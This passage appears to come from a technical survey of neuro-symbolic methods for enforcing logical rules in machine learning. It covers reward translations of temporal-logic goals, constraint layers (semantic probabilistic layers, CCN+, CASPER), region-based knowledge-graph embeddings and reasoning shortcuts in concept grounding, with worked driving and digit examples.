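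The reason is that tiny changes in probability can reverse which action is safest. Suppose a car can circle a ring road forever or take an exit that always ends in a crash. If the ring road is perfectly safe, circling is best. But if each lap carries a one-in-a-million risk of a crash, and the exit has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to permanent safety, the exit is best, because a car that circles forever is certain to crash eventually. Such small changes in probability barely alter discounted values, so a reward that makes the exit the best choice in the second environment must make it nearly optimal in the first, where it always leads to a crash.

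This theorem doesn't rule out the translation to average rewards, because average rewards are as sensitive to tiny probabilities as safety goals are. But this sensitivity also makes average rewards as hard to learn as safety goals. For example, suppose one ring road is perfectly safe and another has a crash risk of one in a million per lap. The probability of never crashing is 1 on the first road and 0 on the second, yet a car has a 90 per cent chance of driving 100,000 laps on the second without crashing. The agent needs more laps to detect a smaller risk, and nobody knows the risk in advance.

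Some algorithms for discounted rewards have a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. With high probability, the number of policies they output that aren't nearly optimal stays within a limit that depends on the size of the problem and the desired accuracy, but not on the transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues prove that no algorithm can give this guarantee for safety goals.

Learning in the limit remains possible. The algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* solves a series of discounted problems. Round k uses a discount factor of 1 − 1/k, an accuracy of 1/k and a failure probability of at most 1/k². These failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail, and from some round on every successful round yields an optimal policy. In the example of the two routes, the discount factor passes the threshold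 of 0.9945 in round 181. Someone who doesn't know the environment's transition probabilities can't tell when that round has come, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy is optimal when training stops.

A deadline makes the problem easier. If the goal must be met within 200 steps, a reward machine can track the run and give a reward of 1 at step 200 if the formula holds. Without discounting, the expected reward then equals the probability of success. But adding a deadline changes the requirement, so whoever wrote the requirement has to agree to the change. Engineers can keep the formula whatever reward they use, and check the finished policy against it, for instance with a model checker, instead of relying on the reward total.

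### Goals that rewards cannot express

Some requirements cannot be written as a formula about single runs. "Always be able to return to the depot" concerns what a robot could do, whether or not it does it. Suppose a robot enters a room and stays there. In one building the door opens from the inside, and in another it has locked. The recorded runs are identical, so any reward computed from them is the same and any LTL formula is true of both or neither, but only the second robot has broken the requirement. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, call such goals modal and show that ordinary reward functions cannot express most of them. An engineer who knows the building can penalise entering rooms with locking doors, but that reward depends on knowing the transitions and won't carry over to the next building.

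Skalse and Abate reach the same conclusion for most goals that involve attitudes to risk, and for most that combine several objectives in some way other than a weighted sum. They require the reward to rank every pair of policies as the goal does, which is stricter than preserving the best policy. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of stating objectives by a similar standard, and finds that LTL, reward machines and average rewards can each express some task that the other two cannot. This is consistent with the translation from LTL to average rewards, which combines a reward machine with averaging and preserves only the best policies. If an agent has to choose between two imperfect policies, for example because the best one takes too many resources to run, that translation may rank them in the wrong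 order.

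## Building rules into a network's layers or embeddings

Even with the best loss that Flinkow and colleagues tested, the verifier could not prove the constraint for some images. If a single violation is unacceptable, an engineer can instead design the network so that no setting of its weights can produce one. Most image classifiers already have a simple design of this kind, ending in a softmax layer that turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and reporting the most probable class. As d'Avila Garcez and Odense point out, this encodes the rule that an image belongs to exactly one class, whatever the weights are. Constraint layers do the same for rules that an engineer writes.

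### Removing the forbidden outputs

Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, replace a classifier's last layer with one that works in three steps. The network first gives every combination of outputs y a provisional probability q(y | x) for the input x. The layer then multiplies this by c(x, y), which is 1 if the combination satisfies the rule and 0 if it doesn't. Finally it divides by the total that remains, so that the probabilities add up to 1 again:

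p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the sum of q(y | x) · c(x, y) over all y.

Take the one-way driving rule, (P ∨ R) → S. Suppose the network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.2, "red light" 0.9 and "stop" only 0.05, so it has seen the light but is about to drive on. If the three are independent, the layer has this effect:

| Pedestrian | Red light | Action | Before | After |
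|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | go | 0.076 | 0.603 |
| no | yes | stop | 0.036 | 0.286 |
| yes | yes | stop | 0.009 | 0.071 |
| no | no | stop | 0.004 | 0.032 |
| yes | no | stop | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| the three forbidden combinations | | | 0.874 | 0 |

The forbidden combinations now have probability zero, but the most probable output is "no pedestrian, no red light, go". The network had correctly given the red light a probability of 0.9, and the layer lowered it to 0.36 because the network had given "go" an even higher probability. The layer can satisfy an implication by changing either side, as can training with a logical loss. An engineer who wants the layer to correct only the action has to treat the pedestrian and the light as given.

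Real tasks have far too many combinations to list. In one test by Ahmed and colleagues, the network looks for the lowest-weight route across a 12 × 12 map from the game Warcraft II. It marks each of the 144 cells as on or off the route, which gives about 2 × 10⁴³ combinations. The layer therefore compiles the rule into a circuit, a graph of additions and multiplications that shares repeated parts of the calculation. If the circuits for the rule and for the probabilities have a suitable structure, computing Z takes time at most proportional to the product of their sizes. For some rules, though, the circuit is too large to build.

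### Moving the scores instead

Other layers keep a separate score for each output and adjust the scores that conflict with the rule. *CCN+*, by Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues, does this for any rule in propositional logic. Its layer handles the outputs in a fixed order and moves each score into the interval the rule allows. If "stop" comes last in the driving example, the layer raises the "stop" score from 0.05 to 0.9, the larger of the scores for the pedestrian and the light.

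*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) extends the approach to outputs with more than two values. Suppose a shape must be yellow, and the network gives yellow a score of 0.3, a second colour 0.5 and a third 0.2. The layer averages yellow's score with those of all colours that score at least as high, here only the second, and then puts yellow ahead by a tiny margin. With a margin of 0.01, yellow gets 0.405, the second colour 0.395 and the third stays at 0.2.

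If a rule links several outputs, a program compiles it before training. Starting from the last output in the order, the program finds each combination of earlier outputs that would leave no permitted value and adds a rule against it. When the network runs, the layer goes through the outputs from first to last and gives each one its highest-scoring value that is still permitted. The added rules ensure that there is always at least one such value.

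The engineer chooses the order, and for the driving rule this choice affects safety, even though both orders below satisfy the rule on every input. With the order pedestrian, light, action, the layer keeps "red light" and changes the action to "stop". With the order action, pedestrian, light, it keeps "go" and then has to output that there is no red light.

Compilation can also hide a contradiction, such as the earlier one between stopping for a red light and never stopping on a railway crossing. Instead of reporting an error, the compiler adds a rule that a red light and a railway crossing never occur together. If the light comes before the crossing in the order, then when a car meets both, the network will output that there is no crossing, and the car will stop on it. The specification-stage check that every situation permits at least one action therefore has to come before compilation.

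CASPER's guarantee is also narrower than that of a semantic probabilistic layer. It covers the highest-scoring value of each output, not the probabilities. After the correction in the driving example, "stop" scores just above one half, so a program that sampled the action from these scores would drive through the red light almost half the time. With a semantic probabilistic layer, every sample from the joint distribution obeys the rule.

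### Accuracy and computing cost

In the route test, Ahmed and colleagues found that a standard network without a constraint layer produced a connected route for 56.9 per cent of the maps. Adding a loss that rewarded valid routes raised this to only 61.2 per cent, while the layer made every route valid. Compared with the standard network, the layer also raised the share of routes that exactly matched the reference from 55.0 per cent to 78.2 per cent, but slightly lowered the share of cells marked correctly, from 97.7 per cent to 96.3 per cent. These two measures can move in opposite directions because a network can mark nearly every cell correctly and still leave a gap in the route.

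Konathala and colleagues repeated the test in November 2026 and added larger maps. They counted a route as correct if no other route had a lower total weight, which is slightly more lenient than requiring an exact match. The figures are percentages of test maps.

| Method | Valid, 12 × 12 | Cheapest, 12 × 12 | Valid, 30 × 30 | Cheapest, 30 × 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No layer | 62.5 | 59.7 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
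| CCN+ | 100 | 74.2 | timed out | timed out |
| CASPER | 100 | 78.7 | 100 | 12.1 |
| CASPER, added only after training | 100 | 78.3 | 100 | 11.5 |
| CASPER, removed after training | 60.5 | 57.8 | 9.4 | 5.7 |

The last two rows show that nearly all the benefit comes from having the layer in place when the network is used. A network trained with the layer doesn't learn the rule well enough to do without it. An engineer can also add the layer to an already trained network and lose little accuracy. On the large maps, every route is valid but only about one in eight is optimal, so full compliance is weak evidence that the answers are good.

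The semantic probabilistic layer timed out on both map sizes, although Ahmed and colleagues had used it on the small maps in 2022. The two results are compatible because Konathala and colleagues stopped any method that needed more than five seconds per training example, and they wrote the rule differently, as a sequence of steps. Their version permits routes that visit a cell twice, so they removed loops before scoring. CASPER took 240 seconds per pass through the training data on a task with 1,024 handwritten digits, where the older exact layers had timed out at 16 digits. CASPER's compilation time can grow exponentially with the number of earlier outputs that restrict a later one.

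*ROAD-R* (2022) adds 243 logical requirements to a collection of road videos. One requirement is that nothing can be both a pedestrian and a cyclist. One unconstrained model broke at least one requirement in at least 92 per cent of its predictions. The constrained version broke none, and its score for detecting road events rose from 30.8 to 31.8 out of 100. Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues (2024) report a similar gain with CCN+, from 28.8 to 30.3, in their paper on *PiShield*, a software package for layers that enforce requirements.

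Those studies come largely from the groups that develop the layers. Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026), in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, tested CCN+ on artificial tasks with 15 yes-or-no outputs and randomly generated rules. They compared it with a solver that replaces a forbidden combination of outputs with the permitted combination that needs the fewest changes. With two clauses per output, CCN+ raised accuracy by 1.0 percentage point and the solver raised it by 3.9. With four, CCN+ lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, roughly the size of the measurement error, and the solver raised it by 1.6. Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest that CCN+ does worse because it corrects one output at a time.

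The most accurate method in these tests had no access to the rules. It predicted the outputs one at a time, using the earlier outputs to predict each new one, and gained 7.5 points with two clauses per output. It broke the rules in 1.1 per cent of cases, compared with 10.5 per cent for the basic network, so it would still need the solver as a final step for any constraint that must never be violated. For the driving rule, the solver can correct a violation by changing either "go" to "stop" or "red light" to "no red light". Each correction takes one change, so the solver won't favour the safe one unless the engineer gives the outputs different weights.

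### Outputs that are numbers

A layer for positions or speeds faces a further difficulty when the permitted region isn't convex, meaning that a straight line between two permitted points can leave the region. For example, a car may pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but the average of those two positions is in the middle of the obstacle. Linear inequalities that must all hold at once can only describe convex regions. The layer in *Beyond the convexity assumption* (2025) also accepts inequalities combined with "or" and "not", so the region can have holes or separate pieces. In tests by Buleshnyi and colleagues, this layer made predictions less accurate than having no layer, and compiling it timed out with more than two clauses per output. The solver improved accuracy in every case.

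In *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction*, Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues (2025) apply the method of Ahmed and colleagues to continuous outputs. They set the probability density to zero outside the permitted region and divide by its integral inside the region. To compute the integral exactly, they build the density from polynomials and cut the region into triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. They need to do this only once, because the network changes the polynomials' coefficients but not the region. For the largest polynomial they used on a detailed campus map, the integration took 17 seconds.

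They marked by hand the areas of the campus that nobody could enter, then used the layer to predict where pedestrians, cyclists and cars would go next. A network with a standard probabilistic output placed between 14 and 21 per cent of its probability in forbidden areas, and an earlier neuro-symbolic system placed between 36 and 49 per cent there. The new layer placed none there and also gave the true positions a higher likelihood. However, these predictions had only two coordinates, and exact integration quickly becomes harder as coordinates are added. The constraint also applies only to single positions, so two permitted positions in a row can lie on opposite sides of a building.

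### What the guarantee covers

With the layer in place, the named outputs satisfy the formula on every input, including images unlike any in the training data. This is the strictest form of agreement with a rule, but a layer can guarantee it only for rules that a program can check from the outputs and known facts about the input. For instance, a layer can't enforce the robustness constraint from the loss experiments, because that constraint refers to the correct class, which nobody knows when the network is in use.

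Outputs can satisfy every rule and still be false. Stoian and colleagues give four clauses for labelling traffic lights. One requires a traffic light to be red, yellow or green, and the other three forbid any two of these colours at once. A network that never reports a traffic light satisfies all four. So does one that reports "red" and "green" together without a traffic light, because the clauses apply only when a traffic light is reported. A layer built from these clauses would let both outputs through, and it would also accept a network whose "red" output responds to green lights.

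### Relations as arrows between points

A constraint layer applies rules to a network's outputs, but engineers can also encode rules as geometric relationships between embeddings. They do this for knowledge graphs, which are large collections of facts such as "Ann is married to Ben", and for ontologies, which add general rules such as "every dog is an animal". They hope to use the geometry to infer missing facts that follow from the rules.

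*Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data* (Bordes, Usunier and colleagues, 2013) introduced TransE, which gives each entity a vector and each relation a vector r. TransE treats the fact "h is related to t" as true if h + r = t. Some rules are easy to express this way. For example, if "parent" has the vector r and "grandparent" has the vector 2r, then every parent of a parent is a grandparent.

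Symmetric relations do not fit. If Ann is married to Ben, then Ben is married to Ann, so

Ann + r = Ben and Ben + r = Ann.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives Ann + 2r = Ann, so r = 0 and Ann = Ben. The spouses in every married couple then share a single point, so any other fact about one becomes true of the other.

In practice TransE only ranks facts by the distance between h + r and t, so one might accept a fact whenever this distance is at most some tolerance δ. Ann and Ben can then have different embeddings, but this creates another error. The differences Ann + r − Ben and Ben + r − Ann add up to 2r, so if neither is longer than δ, r isn't either. But the length of r is the distance for "Ann is married to Ann", and for the same statement about any other entity. Accepting one couple's marriage in both directions therefore means accepting that every entity in the graph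 is married to itself.

Bilinear models multiply the vectors instead. Each relation has a matrix M, and the model accepts a fact if hᵀMt reaches a threshold, where h and t are the vectors of the two entities. Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert (2018), in *From Knowledge Graph Embedding to Ontology Embedding?*, show that such models can't properly represent both "a mother is a parent" and "a father is a parent". For the first rule to hold at every pair of vectors, the matrices for "mother" and "parent" must be multiples of each other, apart from degenerate cases. The second rule requires the same of "father" and "parent". "Mother" and "father" then differ only in their thresholds, so in the model every mother is a father or every father is a mother.

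This result concerns all vectors, not only those of the entities in the graph. With enough dimensions, some bilinear models can reproduce any finite list of facts, including one in which all recorded mothers and fathers are parents. But the rule then holds only because the vectors were fitted to those facts, and it may fail for an entity added later.

### Concepts as regions

Regions represent hierarchies more naturally than points do. Suppose each concept is represented by a box with sides parallel to the axes. Let "dog" cover the values 2 to 3 on the first axis and 1 to 2 on the second, and let "animal" cover 0 to 5 and 0 to 4. The dog box lies inside the animal box, so any vector the model counts as a dog also counts as an animal, even if it belongs to an entity added later. A program can check the rule that every dog is an animal by comparing the ends of the two boxes on each axis. If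 the animal box lies inside a box for "living thing", the rule that every dog is a living thing follows without further training.

Boxes can represent symmetric relations too. In *BoxE* (2020), Abboud, Ceylan and colleagues give a relation one box for its first entity and one for its second, and let each entity shift the position of its partner. A relation is symmetric if its two boxes are identical, and the two entities can still have different positions. But BoxE can't represent the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, which TransE represents easily.

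Boxes also cannot represent some sets of rules, however many dimensions they have. For example, suppose employees may hold any two of a vault's three keys but never all three, and for each pair of keys some employee holds both. Every two of the three "key holder" boxes must then overlap. On each axis, this gives three intervals that overlap in pairs, and such intervals always share a value. These shared values are the coordinates of a point inside all three boxes, which represents an employee with every key. Regions of other shapes can avoid this. For example, the three sides of a triangle meet in pairs at the corners but have no point common to all three.

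Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert studied convex regions in general, representing each relation as a region in the space of pairs of vectors. They proved that convex regions can exactly represent any set of quasi-chained rules. A rule is quasi-chained if its conditions can be ordered so that each shares at most one variable with those before it. For example, "If x is a parent of y and y is a parent of z, then x is a grandparent of z" is quasi-chained because its two conditions share only y.

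The rule "Nobody is both a teammate and an opponent of the same person" does not qualify, because its two conditions share both variables. Suppose players a and b each count as their own teammate and are opponents of each other. The teammate region then contains the pairs (a, a) and (b, b), and the opponent region contains (a, b) and (b, a). Both sets of pairs have the same midpoint. Since both regions are convex, they both contain that midpoint, so they overlap however many dimensions there are.

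More recent models try to represent more kinds of rules. *TransBox* (2025), by Yang, Chen and Sattler, gives each relation a box of permitted differences between vectors instead of TransE's single vector. An entity can then be related to many others, and a description such as "something that has a dog" is also represented by a box. In *Faithful Differentiable Reasoning with Reshuffled Region-based Embeddings* (2025), Pavlović, Sallinger and Schockaert argue that earlier region models are limited because they compare two entities one coordinate at a time. Their model can compare different coordinates with each other. It can represent any set of rules of the grandparent type, but only for conclusions that take a limited number of steps to derive.

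### Exact embeddings and trained ones

An embedding can satisfy every rule in an ontology and also make statements true that don't follow from those rules. For example, if all concepts have the same box, every dog is an animal, but every animal is also a dog. An embedding is *strongly faithful* to an ontology if every statement in the ontology's language is true in the embedding exactly when the ontology entails it.

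Lacerda, Ozaki and Guimarães (2024), in *Strong Faithfulness for ELH Ontology Embeddings*, prove that every consistent ontology in normalised ELH has a strongly faithful embedding with convex regions. This language can express "every A that is also a B is a C", "every A is related by r to some B" and "whatever is related by r is also related by s", but it has no "or" and no general "not".

The proof starts from a finite model in which only the ontology's consequences hold, and gives each element a vector of zeros and ones. Take an ontology with the rule that every dog is an animal and the fact that Rex is a dog. A simplified version of the construction uses one coordinate each for "is Rex", "is a dog" and "is an animal". Rex becomes (1, 1, 1), a dog about which nothing else is known becomes (0, 1, 1), and an animal about which nothing else is known becomes (0, 0, 1). The region for "dog"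 is the line segment between the first two points, and the region for "animal" is the triangle formed by all three. The segment lies inside the triangle, as the rule requires. The unspecified animal lies outside the "dog" region, so the embedding doesn't make every animal a dog.

The full construction needs a coordinate for every individual, every concept, and every combination of a relation with an element of the model. An ontology with 1,000 concepts and 10 relations whose model has 1,000 elements would need 11,000 dimensions, while trained embeddings typically have a few hundred or fewer. If the regions can have any shape, a single dimension is enough, because each element can have its own point on a line and each concept can be a list of points. But such an embedding is only a lookup table, so it gives no reason to classify a new entity as a dog when it is close to several dogs.

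These theorems guarantee that a suitable arrangement exists, but not that training will find it. Training usually lowers a loss that measures how far one box sticks out of another, and stops before the loss reaches zero. In many dimensions, even a small remaining loss can leave most of a box outside the one that should contain it. If the dog box sticks out of the animal box by 1 per cent of its width on each of 200 axes, only 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent, of its volume is inside the animal box. All the known dogs may lie in that part, in which case tests on known entities would not detect the error.

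After training, an engineer can check each rule of the form "every A is a B" exactly by comparing the two boxes to see whether A's lies inside B's. If "every dog is an animal" fails, enlarging the animal box until it contains the dog box repairs the rule. The larger box may now overlap with one that should be separate, such as "plant", so the engineer needs to check the other rules again. For a simple hierarchy, the engineer can make violations impossible from the start by having the network store the ends of the dog box as fractions of the animal box's width. The dog box then stays inside the animal box whatever values training produces.

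## Checking that the network's concepts match the rules' symbols

A constraint layer can make every output obey the driving rule, but it cannot ensure that the "pedestrian" output responds to pedestrians. Training data often contain no direct information about this link between symbols and things in the world, called grounding, because they record whether the car should stop but not why.

### Counting the wrong groundings

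One example is the two-way rule "stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light". An image can contain neither, only a pedestrian, only a red light, or both. The example assumes that the concept extractor always gives the same report for a given true combination. For each true combination, the table lists the reports that leave the stop or go answer unchanged.

| In the image | Right answer | Reports that give the right answer |
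|---|---|---|
| Neither | go | neither |
| Pedestrian only | stop | pedestrian only, red light only, both |
| Red light only | stop | pedestrian only, red light only, both |
| Both | stop | pedestrian only, red light only, both |

The extractor can therefore ground the two symbols in 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways without giving a wrong answer. One of these is the intended grounding, and the other 26 are reasoning shortcuts. The shortcuts include reporting "red light" for everything that requires a stop, and swapping pedestrians and red lights. More driving data with the same labels cannot distinguish the intended grounding from the shortcuts, because all 27 give the right answer on every possible image.

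In general, M combinations that lead to the same answer multiply the count by M to the power M. Xu (2026) points out in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* that the full rules for the BDD-OIA driving data use 20 yes-or-no concepts to determine four actions. There are about a million combinations of concepts and at most 16 combinations of actions, so at least 65,536 combinations of concepts must lead to the same answer.

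### Adding a second task

Suppose engineers also train the extractor on an emergency vehicle. On an emergency run, this vehicle may pass a red light, so it must stop exactly when there is a pedestrian. The same extractor now has to produce the right answer under both rules.

When an image shows only a red light, the ordinary car must stop and the emergency vehicle must be let through, so the extractor has to report "red light only". When an image shows a pedestrian, both vehicles must stop whether or not the light is red, so the extractor can report "pedestrian only" or "both" for either kind of image. This leaves 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 groundings.

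All four remaining groundings detect pedestrians correctly and differ only in what they report about the light when a pedestrian is present, which affects neither vehicle. The three wrong ones would matter if someone reused the extractor to count how often the car meets a red light. An extra task removes a shortcut only if its answers depend on the distinction the shortcut gets wrong and the training data contain the relevant situations. If the emergency recordings never show a red light without a pedestrian, 12 groundings remain instead of 4.

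It's easy to misjudge which extra tasks will rule out wrong readings. Marconato and colleagues consider a network that learns to read the digits in two pairs, (4, 5) and (3, 2), from the sum of each pair. If it must also determine whether the first digit is larger, it can still answer correctly while reading 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 1, 4, 3 and 6. Replacing the comparison with the product, as they suggest, also leaves a wrong reading. They state that only the intended reading gives the right sums and products, but a network that swaps 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 gets both right too, because order doesn't affect either. Ruling out every wrong reading requires the sum, the product and the comparison together.

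The same ambiguity affects goals over time. In one game, an agent must collect a pickaxe and a gem before it reaches a door. Swapping the symbols for the two objects doesn't affect its reward, since it needs both and can collect them in either order. The error appears when someone reuses the symbols in a task that needs only the gem.

### Four causes

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, gave the first systematic account of reasoning shortcuts. The later overview by Marconato and colleagues sets out the general formula for the count. Let g be the true combination of concepts, α(g) the one that the extractor reports, and β the function that applies the rules. The number of shortcuts is the number of maps α that the network can learn and that satisfy

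β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data,

minus one for the intended map. The formula shows four places where an engineer can intervene.

The *knowledge* determines β. If the rules gave a different answer for each of the four combinations, no shortcut would be possible. The *data* determine which values of g the condition covers, which is why the missing red lights raised the count from 4 to 12. The *loss* determines which maps count as optimal. If it also penalised extractors that report two different combinations as the same one, only the orderings of the three "stop" combinations would remain, reducing the 27 groundings to 6.

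The fourth cause is the *family of learnable maps*. Suppose one detector receives only the people in the image and another receives only the traffic light. On a clear road, neither detector can fire, because that would stop the car. A pedestrian alone must stop the car, so the first detector has to fire for pedestrians. Likewise, the second has to fire for red lights, which leaves only the intended grounding. Separate detectors do not always rule out unintended groundings. If the rule tests whether exactly one of two handwritten bits is a 1, a network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still answers correctly.

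### What correct answers guarantee

A theorem from 2024, which Marconato and colleagues review, shows that correct answers alone cannot limit the error in the concepts. It uses a score, which is the number of concept combinations that the rules exclude for each answer, averaged over the answers in the data. If half the frames call for a stop, the driving rule scores 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. The highest possible score for four combinations is 3, reached only when the rules allow exactly one combination for each answer. If the score is lower and the network can learn any map, some extractor has a label loss of zero and an arbitrarily large concept loss. A car could therefore pass any number of stop-or-go tests without giving evidence that it recognises pedestrians.

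The overview also gives two sets of conditions under which correct answers do guarantee correct concepts. The first set requires that the shortcut count be zero, that each image determine its concepts, and that the concepts determine the answer. The inference layer must also become less certain when it receives a mixture of two concept combinations with different answers, which is true of layers based on probabilistic logic but not of every fuzzy logic. Under these conditions, and assuming unlimited data, any network that fits the labels perfectly has the intended concepts on the kind of data it was trained on.

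The other guarantee holds for finite data. It requires that one network reads each of k independent inputs separately, as when it reads two digits and the label gives their sum, and that k copies of one concept never give the same answer as k copies of another. Addition meets the second condition. If a network reads every 3 as a 4, it will add two 3s to get 8, which doesn't match the label 6. Under these conditions, the concept error is at most proportional to the k-th root of the label error. For two digits, a label error of 1 per cent limits the concept error only to the order of 10 per cent, so even with this guarantee a network can get concepts wrong considerably more often than answers.

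### Shortcuts as symmetries

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats matching concepts to symbols as a puzzle in which each network output needs a label and the rules restrict which labels are allowed. A shortcut is any solution other than the intended one. Many shortcuts come from symmetries, which are relabellings that turn every solution into another solution.

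In one example, four outputs must receive the labels 0, 1, 2 and 3, each used once. The first and fourth must add up to 3, and so must the second and third. Eight assignments satisfy these rules. Revealing the true label of the first output also fixes the fourth and leaves two assignments. The rules fall into two unconnected parts, so the engineer also needs the label of the second or third output to determine the rest.

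In another example, three outputs must have labels that each exceed the previous one by 1, with 0 following 2. The intended labels are 0, 1, 2, but 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 also work. The rules connect all the outputs, and swapping any two labels breaks a rule, so an engineer who tested only for swaps would wrongly conclude that the rules have a single solution. Revealing the correct label of any one output identifies the intended solution.

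Takemura and colleagues provide a program that searches for a second solution and, if it finds one, adds known labels until only the intended solution remains. The search is exact, but deciding whether the intended solution is the only one is coNP-complete, so the program's running time can grow exponentially with the number of concepts.

Their definition of a symmetry applies one relabelling to all outputs, which makes sense if every output is a digit. Xu shows that it doesn't fit the driving data or three other benchmarks on which they tested it, because a colour and a shape have no labels in common. Padding all the label sets to the same size would force a fit, but on a benchmark of simple 3D objects, symmetries then wrongly appear not to account for 90.91 per cent of the pairs of solutions. Giving each concept its own relabelling produces the correct figure, which is zero. The padded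 method's result also changes with the order in which a configuration file lists the attributes.

### Shortcuts in trained networks

MNIST-Half is a small digit task on which label accuracy and concept accuracy can be compared exactly. Its training data contain only four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Takemura and Inoue (2026) note in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* that three ways of assigning values to the digits fit all four sums. In the table, the four sums are assumed to be equally common.

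| Network reads 2, 3, 4 as | Training sums correct | Training digits correct | Sums correct for all pairs of digits 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3, 2, 3 | 100% | 50% | 32% |
| 4, 1, 2 | 100% | 50% | 32% |

All three networks would get a perfect score on a test with sums like those in the training data. If the network could output all ten digits instead of only five, six readings would fit instead of three.

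Trained networks do learn concepts that don't match the rules' symbols. In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier method that searches for concepts consistent with each label. On an addition task restricted to pairs of two even or two odd digits, it identified only 27 per cent of the digits correctly. On 4 × 4 Sudoku boards labelled only as valid or invalid, it identified 32 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A network cannot learn which digit is which from the Sudoku labels alone, because permuting the four digits never changes whether a board is valid.

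With more complete data, shortcuts can be rare and predictable. Xu trained networks on arithmetic with handwritten digits and looked for cases where they got the right answer but misread the digits. All 94 cases had a product of zero, as the theory predicted, because one factor can be any digit if the other is 0. None occurred at the 48 answers where the theory had ruled shortcuts out. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 acted as zero, every shortcut involved 7 instead. The networks made 9.4 such errors per training run, compared with the 6.2 expected if they misread each digit independently.

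Networks that confuse pedestrians with red lights on BDD-OIA tend to be very confident about both concepts, so a high probability for "red light" doesn't show that the network's concept matches the rule's symbol. The overview by Marconato and colleagues compares ten remedies across benchmarks. Researchers had tested four of them, including concept labels, on BDD-OIA, and none of the four removed all the shortcuts.

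### Diagnosis

An engineer can estimate the risk of shortcuts before training. A tool called countrss expresses the number of shortcuts as a logic problem and counts its solutions with an approximate solver. The engineer has to know the rules and which combinations of concepts occur in the data. The method also requires that the network process each object separately, since the problem would otherwise be far too large. The program by Takemura and colleagues checks only whether any shortcut exists.

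After training, the most reliable test is to label the concepts in a sample of images and tabulate the extractor's outputs against the labels. An overall accuracy figure can hide the problem if pedestrians are rare, so the table should show every combination of concepts separately. A simpler measure, called collapse, is the share of combinations that the extractor never outputs. An extractor that outputs only "neither" and "red light only" covers two of the four combinations, so its collapse is 0.5. But an extractor that swaps pedestrians and red lights still outputs all four, so its collapse is 0, the same as a perfect extractor's.

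When engineers have no concept labels, they can train several networks from different starting points and compare their concepts. If the networks are equally accurate but assign different concepts to the same inputs, at least one has learned a shortcut. Agreement doesn't rule out a shortcut, because all the networks may have learned the same one.

### Remedies and their costs

The next table applies several remedies to the driving rule, one at a time.

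| Added to the driving rule | Groundings left | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27 | none |
| Concept labels for images with only a pedestrian or only a red light | 3 | people have to label concepts |
| A rule that red and green lights never appear together | 9 | an expert has to find a suitable rule |
| The emergency task | 4 | a second set of labelled drives |
| Reconstruction of the input | 6 | a second network |
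| Separate detectors | 1 | someone has to locate the objects first |

*Concept labels* are the most direct remedy, but they constrain the network only on the combinations of concepts they cover. If no labelled image shows a pedestrian and a red light together, a flexible network can fit all the labels and still output any concepts that lead to "stop" for that combination. Labelling every combination requires four kinds of image in this example and about a million for the full BDD-OIA rules.

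*Prototypes* reduce the labelling needed. Galván-López and colleagues use one labelled image per concept and altered copies of it. Their program lists combinations of concepts that fit an image's label, scores each by how closely the image resembles the labelled examples, and trains the network towards the best matches. This raised the share of correctly identified digits from 27 to 96 per cent on the addition task and from 32 to 99 per cent on Sudoku. The method requires the network to represent images of the same concept similarly. This holds for handwritten digits but much less for pedestrians, and prototypes, like some other remedies, did not remove all the shortcuts on BDD-OIA.

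*Edited knowledge* needs no new labels. Suppose the extractor recognises green lights correctly, and a new rule forbids red and green from appearing together. If the extractor classifies pedestrians as red lights, its output breaks the rule whenever someone crosses at a green light. The figure of 9 depends on the network recognising pedestrians in the same way whatever the light shows. If it can treat frames without a green light differently, all 27 groundings remain possible on those frames. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) found that general background facts improved the concepts only where they resolved an ambiguity left by the labels. Some tasks have no suitable rule to add. In arithmetic, for example, any extra rule would change what addition means.

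*Multi-task training* needs labels only for answers, which are often cheaper to collect than labels for concepts. The hard part is finding a task that separates the right combinations, and there is no efficient general method for constructing one.

*Reconstruction* adds a second network, the decoder, that has to rebuild the image from the reported concepts. If the extractor reports a 2 and a 5 as the same digit, the decoder lacks the information to draw the right one. This rules out both wrong readings in MNIST-Half, because each merges two digits, but it doesn't rule out swaps. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) had already described such limits for both reconstruction and concept labels. Swaps are easier to repair than merged concepts, since an engineer can use a few labelled images to rename the outputs after training. On street scenes, however, the decoder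 would have to draw a pedestrian against a background that the concepts don't describe, so reconstruction is impractical without boxes or outlines around the objects. *Separate detectors* also need these boxes or outlines, and the tools that supply them make errors.

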